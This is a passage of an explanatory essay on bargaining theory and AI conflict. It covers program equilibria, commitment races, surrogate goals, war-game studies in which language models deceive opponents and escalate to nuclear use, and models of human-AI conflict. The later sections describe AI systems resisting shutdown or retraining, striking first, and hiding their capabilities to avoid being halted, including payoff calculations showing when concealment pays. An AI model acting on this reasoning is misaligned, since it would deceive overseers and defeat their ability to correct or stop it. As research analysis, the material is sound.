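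Partial progress could make things worse, because AIs may make more threats when their commitments are more credible. More reliable commitments also made deadlock more likely in the earlier model where each side tried to claim almost everything.

Even if AI systems could inspect each other perfectly and make perfectly binding promises, they could still make incompatible commitments. Two AIs may each bind themselves before learning what the other has done, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters cross in the post. Clifton calls this miscoordination and treats it as a separate cause of conflict.

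An AI might also have goals that make fighting attractive. Suppose two AIs are dividing $100 and fighting is worth $30 to each. If each is spiteful and counts every dollar its rival gets as a loss of 50 cents, each will demand at least about $43, and the bargaining range shrinks from $30–70 to about $43–57. If each counts a rival's dollar as a full dollar lost, the only split both would accept is an even one, which they value no more than war. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely. But developers could accidentally encourage milder spite if they selected AIs for beating their opponents rather than for doing well themselves.

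### Programs that read each other

Economists and computer scientists study code-reading with program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that will choose an action, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. This lets players make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to. People already use simple versions of these, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions legal contracts and shops that promise to match a competitor's price.

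The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs below list the first player's result first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects, and could get at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players cooperate although they meet only once and no court enforces their agreement.

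This solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two programs defect against each other, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Two AIs from different companies are very unlikely to have identical code.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a sturdier program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise does whatever the opponent's program would do against it. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level of the simulation happens to cooperate. Every level above then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95 percent of the time, so the defector gets only 1.1 on average instead of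 the 2 it could have had by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind respond identically to opponents that behave identically, so a stray comment in an opponent's code does no harm.

Even so, a program that can read its opponent may have no reason to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the equilibrium of the ordinary game is also an equilibrium of the program game. If both players submit programs that ignore the opponent and always defect, neither gains by switching to a different program.

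Program games also have too many equilibria to settle a bargain. Tennenholtz proved that any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be supported by some pair of programs. In the $100 example, that includes every split that gives each AI at least $30. Each AI could submit a program that insists on $60 and fights any program that refuses, and the two would then fight despite understanding each other's programs perfectly.

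### Choosing a program before the bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) examines how AIs might come to choose such programs. The model is a framework for reasoning and does not yet predict how often AIs would fight. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, might be negotiating over computing power, a legal settlement or the goals of an AI they are building together. The model divides their interaction into the periods before and after a time T, when each first knows which single program the other has committed to.

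After T, the programs make demands and state what each AI will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. Otherwise, each AI does what its program stated, which may be to fight or to leave the resource alone.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands all of a resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it fights unless it gets at least half. If Bob's program would accept anything to avoid a fight, Alice gets everything. If Bob's program is the same as hers, neither can prove that the other would give in, and they can split the resource evenly. If Bob's program insists on 70 percent whatever happens, they fight.

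Before T, each AI can restrict what its program will do without choosing the whole program at once. For instance, it might hand its later decisions to a successor that follows a fixed rule of impartiality. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to bind itself.

Each AI also decides what to learn about the other. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might quickly commit to a high demand, expecting her to learn of it and give way. If she closes the channel through which she would learn of his commitment, he has less reason to make it. Schelling's society gave a similar advantage to a person known to be unable to receive messages. But Bob may close his channel too, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

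In DiGiovanni's model, all commitments are fully credible and nobody has private information, so any conflict must have another cause. The model does not assume that the AIs reach a Nash equilibrium, so each may be wrong about what the other will do.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and that each can lock in a demand for $60 before learning whether the other has done so. If only one does, it gets $60 and the other accepts $40. If neither does, they split the money evenly. If both do, they fight, which is worth $30 to each. Let r be the probability that Alice gives to Bob's locking in his demand. Locking in hers is worth

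60(1 − r) + 30r = 60 − 30r,

and holding back is worth

50(1 − r) + 40r = 50 − 10r.

Locking in is better when r is below 0.5. Suppose each AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will lock in. Each expects $51 from locking in and $47 from holding back, so both lock in and fight. Each AI made the right choice given its beliefs, but it underestimated the chance that the other would lock in.

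In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits half the time and they fight 25 percent of the time. Without the equilibrium assumption, a fight can be certain with the same payoffs. AIs that have never dealt with each other may have no good way to correct their beliefs before they commit. This seems a good reason not to assume equilibrium, although shared training data or a record of similar negotiations could make their expectations more alike.

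### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AIs may hurry into such commitments. The argument concerns agents that judge choices only by their expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in, and it gives in to a credible threat even if the threatener has behaved outrageously. So when two such agents play Chicken, where drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, whoever throws out the steering wheel first wins.

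Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns or thinks much, although both would do better if both waited.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and go to war.

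The disagreement can be small. Suppose A's gain is proportional to its share of a resource, B's gain grows with the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives A about 67 percent of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62 percent. If A has bound itself to fight for the first division and B for the second, both end up with nothing because of a dispute over about 5 percent of the resource.

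One objection is that highly intelligent AIs would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make them do so before they have thought enough to find better ones. A second objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. The reply is that an AI could bind itself more easily and might care less about its reputation. People also do fight, especially where no authority keeps order. A third objection is that an AI hasty enough to join such a race would make so many other rash decisions that it wouldn't be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

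In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could avoid these races. An AI could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The proposal might still stop a small clash between demands from becoming a disaster, but the author no longer thought it would prevent the race.

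Each AI might also promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clash, but a rival that knew about this promise could safely demand more. Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness, in which an agent refuses unfair demands just often enough that a rival does better to ask for what the agent considers fair. In the $100 example, an AI that considered $50 fair would accept a demand for $60 slightly less than two times in three. The rival would then expect slightly less than $50, so it would gain by asking for $50 instead. The policy deters a rival that knows about it before committing. If the rival commits first because it expects a more compliant opponent, the AIs will still fight about one time in three.

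The argument for a race is strongest when commitments are irrevocable and the parties will meet only once. AIs have less reason to hurry if they expect many negotiations or can delay when a commitment becomes binding. Kokotajlo is also uncertain that the problem is big. But the incentive to commit early doesn't depend on stupidity, so greater intelligence alone may not remove it.

### Disclosure with conditions

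AIs could also reduce conflict by revealing secrets under agreed conditions. In the earlier example of two armies of unknown quality, no procedure could guarantee peace, because a side with a weak army could pretend to have a strong one. This problem may disappear if a strong side can prove its strength. Strong sides would then provide the proof, and any side that stayed silent would look weak, a process economists call unravelling.

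Disclosure can fail if the proof would also reveal something else. Suppose A and B both have strong armies, each has an even chance of winning $100, and war costs each $10. To prove its strength, A would have to let B inspect its army, and B would discover a flaw that raised its own chance of winning to 80 percent. A's expected payoff from fighting would fall from $40 to $10, so B could demand far more. A would therefore keep its military information secret, as Japan did in 1904, when its plan depended on striking first.

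A could instead disclose the information only if B first commits to dividing the money by the original odds and never exploiting the flaw. B would then learn that A is strong, and each would get $50. Clifton reports a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that when AIs can make such conditional disclosures and commitments, there is always an equilibrium without costly conflict. Alternatively, copies of the two AIs could inspect each other privately and report only what the originals need to reach a bargain.

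Both sides must be able to check that the disclosure is true and complete enough to set the terms, and A must be able to trust that B won't use what it learns. It may be very hard to prove that no copy of B remembers the flaw. Also, the result shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, so the AIs could still fail to coordinate on it.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) calls a change to how agents bargain "safe" if it makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. Unlike a rule for dividing the prize, a safe Pareto improvement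 does not require the parties to agree on what is fair.

One version is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose B demands $10 from A and threatens to destroy something worth $50 to A. A gives in 60 percent of the time, and B carries out the threat the rest of the time, at a cost to B of $5. On average, A loses $26, made up of $6 in payments and $20 in destruction, and B gains $4.

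Now suppose that A comes to care just as much about preventing B from running a harmless computer simulation of clouds. B can threaten to run the simulation instead, which would cost B $4. If A still gives in 60 percent of the time, B gains $4.40 on average. By its original values, A loses only $6 on average, because when it refuses, B simulates clouds rather than destroying anything. Both sides are better off, even though B's demand is the same.

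B will switch to the new threat only if it can verify that A is about as likely to give in to it as to the old one. If A gave in to the cloud threat only 30 percent of the time, B would gain 20 cents and would go back to the old threat. A may also need to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If A first decided how to respond to threats while knowing that they would be harmless, it might choose to resist more often, and B would have reason to refuse the arrangement.

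In another version, the AIs make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they simulate the war instead of fighting it and honour the result. This resembles Powell's weighted coin toss, and it also works only if the loser is bound to accept defeat. If Alice and Bob both lock in a demand for $60, a simulated war with even odds is worth $50 to each, compared with $30 for a real one.

Making conflict less destructive may encourage higher demands. With a simulated war, locking in $60 is worth 60 − 10r to Alice and holding back is worth 50 − 10r, so she locks in the demand regardless of what she believes about Bob. If Bob then refuses to take part in the simulation, her higher demand may cause a real war.

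DiGiovanni therefore considers rules that would keep demands unchanged. Under one rule, an AI must demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. A stricter rule requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. An AI that always demands 60 percent follows the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known of the refusal.

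A program can include such a rule. In DiGiovanni's example, A demands half the influence over a future AI's values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause under which it tries to seize control without using the device if the other program has a similar clause and their demands clash. They may still fight, but without the device. If only one program has the clause, that program acts as it would have without the clause.

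The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which is another bargaining problem. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each side would choose the same one and end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. But the proof assumes that the AIs commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect others to punish them for taking part. DiGiovanni wants to relax or examine all three assumptions, and says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it could invite exploitation.

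Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards. In some settings, the paper gives efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If the AI could not reach anyone in an emergency, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. The case for acting now is plausible but speculative. It depends on future AIs being capable enough to bind themselves reliably, but not wise enough to avoid or repair a bad early commitment.

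### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already play negotiation and war games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several early models run invented countries. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is now mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have replaced the ones it tested.

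Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

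At least one model used nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in every game, and tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use in battle) in 95 percent of games. An announcement by King's College London, where Payne works, describes the 95 percent as threats, but the paper counts actual use. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 made less extreme choices that accidents escalated to all-out war. After a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

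The models also deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which helped build trust. In the middle range, its actions went beyond its announcements 70 percent of the time. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that the models' grasp of deception was surprising. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

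No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models avoided concessions to protect their reputations. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a model trying to win little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, as with the two completely spiteful AIs, so the two sides had little to bargain over apart from avoiding mutual destruction.

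Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached a decisive result in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns. Two games are too few to support a general claim. The instructions may also have affected the models' reasoning, since they described one leader as unpredictable and models playing that role then wrote about unpredictability as a strategy. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its distinctive style.

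Later experiments show how much the set-up matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could launch a nuclear strike on an opponent unable to retaliate. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but did not mention morality or casualties. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test with English instructions, telling Claude to reason in Japanese instead of English lowered the rate from 93 to 37 percent. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in all four languages tested. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the high rates partly reflect how the models play games.

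Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models to recommend an action in a single decision. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, although some recommended threatening to use them in more than 20 percent. Models asked the same crisis question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

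The models can produce threats and deceive an opponent when a game rewards it. But how often they do so in these studies depends too heavily on the rules and wording to predict what an AI would do with real authority. In a role-play, a model loses nothing if its country is destroyed, and it may behave differently in a situation it treats as real. The models also could not inspect each other or make binding commitments, so the results provide little evidence about whether those abilities would prevent a conflict.

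A small check by Jensen and colleagues suggests that multiple-choice questions may also keep models from proposing conditional deals. In questions about arms control, the models could reject both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" and suggest something else. They did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) come closer to testing the theory by having language models write programs that can read each other's code. Some of the models' programs cooperated, but others were deceptive even though their opponents could read them.

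## Could the growing power of AI lead to war?

Two AI systems may be able to read each other's code and bind themselves by changing it, which human governments cannot do. People bargaining with AI would face an opponent whose power might grow faster than any state's ever has, and rapid shifts in power can make even well-informed states fight. The same reasoning applies to two states when one is about to gain a decisive lead through AI.

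### Sizing up an unfamiliar opponent

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to people and AI systems with roughly human-level power. These systems have goals that conflict with people's and can plan around what others will do. They wouldn't need a state of their own to fight, because they could act together inside human countries, as the sides in a civil war do. As in other conflicts, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but Goldstein argues that people and AI would be unusually likely to fail to reach it.

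One reason AI could lead to war is that nobody would know who was stronger. Developers test AI on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but a 90 percent exam score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. There is no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. The two sides might fight over computer networks instead of land, and biological weapons would not affect software. An AI may also behave differently in a new setting than it did in tests.

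Two sides that are uncertain who would win a war could still reach a settlement if, for example, both put the odds at 50 percent. Goldstein expects people and AI to reach different estimates because they may analyse the same evidence in different ways. This resembles Kirshner's objection to Fearon, and sharing information would not resolve the disagreement. People may also be overconfident if they think of AI as a docile tool. Suppose war over $100 costs each side $20. If people are certain of winning, they will demand at least $80. An AI that puts its own chances at 50 percent will demand at least $30. These demands add up to more than $100, so no split satisfies both.

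### Promises that growing power would undo

Even with accurate estimates, people might not trust an AI to keep a bargain once it became stronger. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power: AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. Under Powell's condition for patient opponents, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning would make people prefer to fight first. An AI that foresaw this might attack before they did.

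Some of the most likely bargains between people and an AI would shift power. An AI that is allowed to improve itself will be stronger at the next negotiation, and one that accepts an off switch will be weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even limited permission to improve would shift power somewhat. Fearon's work on dividing territory suggests a partial answer, which is to move in steps that each change the odds of winning a war only slightly. This might work for small upgrades, but it would be harder with an off switch, because a working switch could change those odds a lot at once.

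A war might also be hard to limit once it had begun. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies can come to expect restraint from each other over borders, cities and civilians. An AI may have no borders, cities or civilians of its own, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. Some of the AI's data centres may also be inside those cities.

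Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a territory for AI, perhaps in Antarctica, whose borders could serve as focal points. Limiting growth addresses the commitment problem most directly. A territory might help to contain a war, but it could also make the AI stronger, just as holding a mountain pass makes a state stronger.

### Could trade keep the peace?

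In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with people's payoff listed first.

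| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An "attack" here is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, including shutting an AI down. The only equilibrium is for both sides to attack. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help either, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack.

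Whether a law against deleting AI systems would help depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose the law leaves an AI that works for people with 1,500 and gives people 3,500. The AI then prefers work to an attack worth 1,000. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it working. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

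Trade is different because it benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so each side has a reason to keep the other able to trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just increase the number of trades required. This is true only if the discounting is mild enough. If each trade is worth a fraction w of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − w), which is more than 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side would need to value next year at least about 80 percent as much as this year, and with one a week, about 97 percent as much. The trading must also have no known end. An AI that expected only 1,000 more useful trades would prefer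 to attack, and people who knew this might attack first.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side will trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If a lasting trading relationship is worth 6,000, a side should attack unless it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. If the relationship is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help create this expectation by showing that people intend to trade.

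People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. A highly capable AI might hire people for the same reason if it is short of computer chips, since paying people to do some of its work would free chips for other work. If it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better to take the energy and let them starve.

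Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it grow rich. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein conclude that in most cases where rights made any difference, they would reduce the danger, because an attack is practically certain in their model without rights. This conclusion relies heavily on the payoffs in the table. If a particular AI would not have attacked anyway, giving it rights could add to its power without preventing a war.

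### A peaceful bargain can still be a bad one

Avoiding war would not guarantee that people did well. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because a powerful AI could seize land and energy or outbid people for them.

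In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. A share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to people, where s is how productive they are with it. Before AI, they have everything and s is 1. If AI raises s to 3, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

Let h be the share that people need, and let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them. Let γ be the damage that people could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of the AI's full output. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

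h < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side is people's leverage, which comes from being needed and from being able to cause harm. Suppose h is one third and the AI would lose half its output without people. The AI could then gain from a deal that gave them up to half of the resources. If it would lose only 20 percent, it would give them at most 20 percent, which is less than h. If people could also destroy a fifth of its output, their leverage would rise to 40 percent and a good deal would be possible again. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold while the damage they could do stayed the same, the share they could destroy, γ, would fall to 2 percent and their leverage to 22 percent, which is again less than h.

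Meeting this condition makes it possible for people to get a good deal but does not guarantee one. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer people little more than what they would get without an agreement or what they need to keep working. Suppose a breakdown in talks would leave them with half of what they had before AI. They might then have to accept a deal worth about that much, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

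Once people have no leverage, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. In the example, if the AI has full bargaining power and can produce 100 units of what it values from each unit of resources, it must give people's welfare about 99 percent of the weight in its decisions, or 99.9 percent if it can produce 1,000 units. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, and they keep rising only if the AI's use for more resources grows without limit. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. People's welfare needed at least 90 percent of the weight in about 42 percent of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it did not.

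Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people's leverage will shrink as AI improves. In the model, both sides can keep gaining if new kinds of work keep people useful. Mohseni also argues, in reply to Salib and Goldstein, that contract and property rights will support trade only as long as the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules.

### Stopping in time

Mohseni also considers what happens if people can halt the development of more powerful AI. They will halt it if they expect the next bargain to be worse for them than the present one. Both sides may lose as a result, since some later division could have been better for both, but the AI cannot commit to offering it. A declining state faces the same problem, except that its alternative is war rather than a halt. A binding promise would solve the problem, but it would have to be enforced against an AI that might later outwit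 its enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI while people can still halt its development.

An AI that cares about people only moderately can make the problem worse. In one numerical example, people wastefully halt development in 65 percent of possible situations when the AI doesn't care about them at all. When the AI gives their welfare 80 percent of the weight, the figure rises to 86 percent, because their present bargain is better and they have more to lose by continuing. The waste disappears only when the weight is close to 100 percent.

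To halt an AI in time, people must know how capable it is. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, hiding reduces its payoff by 2, and tests detect the deception half the time. Hiding is then worth 3 on average, compared with 0 for honesty. If tests caught 90 percent of attempts, the AI would do better by being honest. An AI that cares about people may also hide its abilities to avoid being halted, so this deception would not prove that its goals were bad. Mohseni suggests basing the decision to halt on more than capability, because a rule based on capability alone rewards concealment.

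### An AI with no need to bargain

An AI far stronger than people might have no reason to bargain with them. Goldstein sets aside AI that is dramatically stronger than people, comparing it to a person stepping on an anthill. Salib and Goldstein also exclude AI that needs nothing from people and could win while losing almost nothing. Mohseni's model covers an AI that neither needs nor fears people. Unless such an AI cares about people, it loses by leaving them any resources. If the AI would lose something by fighting, a bargaining range still exists, but people may get very little. For example, an AI that is certain to win, but would lose 1 percent of what is at stake by fighting, will leave people at most 1 percent to avoid war.

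According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett took the opposite view in 2024, arguing that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and satisfying people takes few resources, it may gain almost nothing by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and it has a reason to resist that even if its goals are limited. If its goals are unlimited, it will always have a use for more land and energy. A population can also shrink without a war. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

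The disagreement is largely about whether the AI would ever have enough. Its independence from people doesn't settle this, because not needing them removes a reason to protect them but doesn't necessarily create a reason to attack them.

### When one state is about to pull ahead

A state may fear a rival's AI even if that AI does what the rival wants. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead through AI far more capable than people. A state might begin with cyberattacks on the computers that train the AI and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from trying to pull ahead.

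The motive is the same as in a preventive war. Suppose AI would raise state A's chance of winning a war against state B from 50 to 95 percent. Under Powell's condition, a patient B would attack first unless war would destroy at least 31 percent of everything. Nuclear war would probably destroy much more, so B has good reason not to start one. Sabotage would do less damage, which makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe, but A might retaliate and the conflict might grow.

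Suppose B would lose 100 units of value if A gained the lead. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of preventing this, uses up 5 units and has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which B would lose 300. The expected loss from sabotage is 35, so B should act only if it thinks A's project is more than 58 percent likely to produce the lead. If B would lose 1,000 from A's lead, a probability of 6 percent would be enough. If the loss were still 100 but sabotage only delayed A and had a 30 percent chance of preventing the lead, B should not act even if it were certain that A would succeed.

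Critics doubt that states could make these judgements. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is hard to see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what it is training or whether researchers have found a method that needs less computing power. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor detection leads to secret arming and to attacks on states that have not armed. Mohseni's point about concealment also seems to apply, because a government that expects sabotage if its AI looks advanced has a reason to make it look ordinary.

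The threshold for an attack is also unclear. AI can improve through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and a state that waits for an unmistakable danger may wait too long. Schelling would advise tying the threat to a visible act, even a somewhat arbitrary one. If the threat were tied to a limit on the size of data centres, a breach would be visible, but the limit might miss progress that comes from better methods. A ban on letting AI conduct AI research without people would address the danger more directly but would be much harder to check.

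It is also unclear how large or lasting the lead would be. A rival might copy the advance within months, or factories and armed forces might take years to make use of it. Against a nuclear power, a lead would probably be decisive only if the leader could use it to disable the other side's nuclear forces or block its missiles. This uncertainty could encourage patience, but as the example shows, a government that imagines a large enough loss may attack on a small suspicion.

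### Removing the motive to attack

Verification would have to reveal an attempt to pull ahead early enough for the other state to respond. The larger the prize, the more reliable verification must be. In the earlier example based on Iraq, detection had to succeed more than 55 percent of the time to deter a secret programme for a weapon worth 60. If a secret AI project would be worth 600 and the other figures stayed the same, detection would have to succeed 93 percent of the time. Inspectors would also have to check computing and research without learning how to sabotage or copy them. Otherwise a state might refuse inspection for the same reason Japan kept its plans secret in 1904.

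Sharing the gains could help, but a rising state that promises to share them later could break its promise once it is stronger. The other state would need something that the rising state could not take back, such as its own working copy of the technology. In the example of states A and B, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, sharing would have to keep A's chance of winning at or below 75 percent. Such sharing might reduce the motive for war while giving more governments control of a dangerous technology.

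Alternatively, the two states could make their gains depend on continued peace. Suppose each controlled equipment that the other needed to run its AI, so that war would destroy 40 percent of everything they had. A's chance of winning would then have to rise by more than 67 percentage points before a patient B was certain to attack, so the rise from 50 to 95 percent would no longer be enough. But the arrangement would protect B only until A could replace B's equipment.
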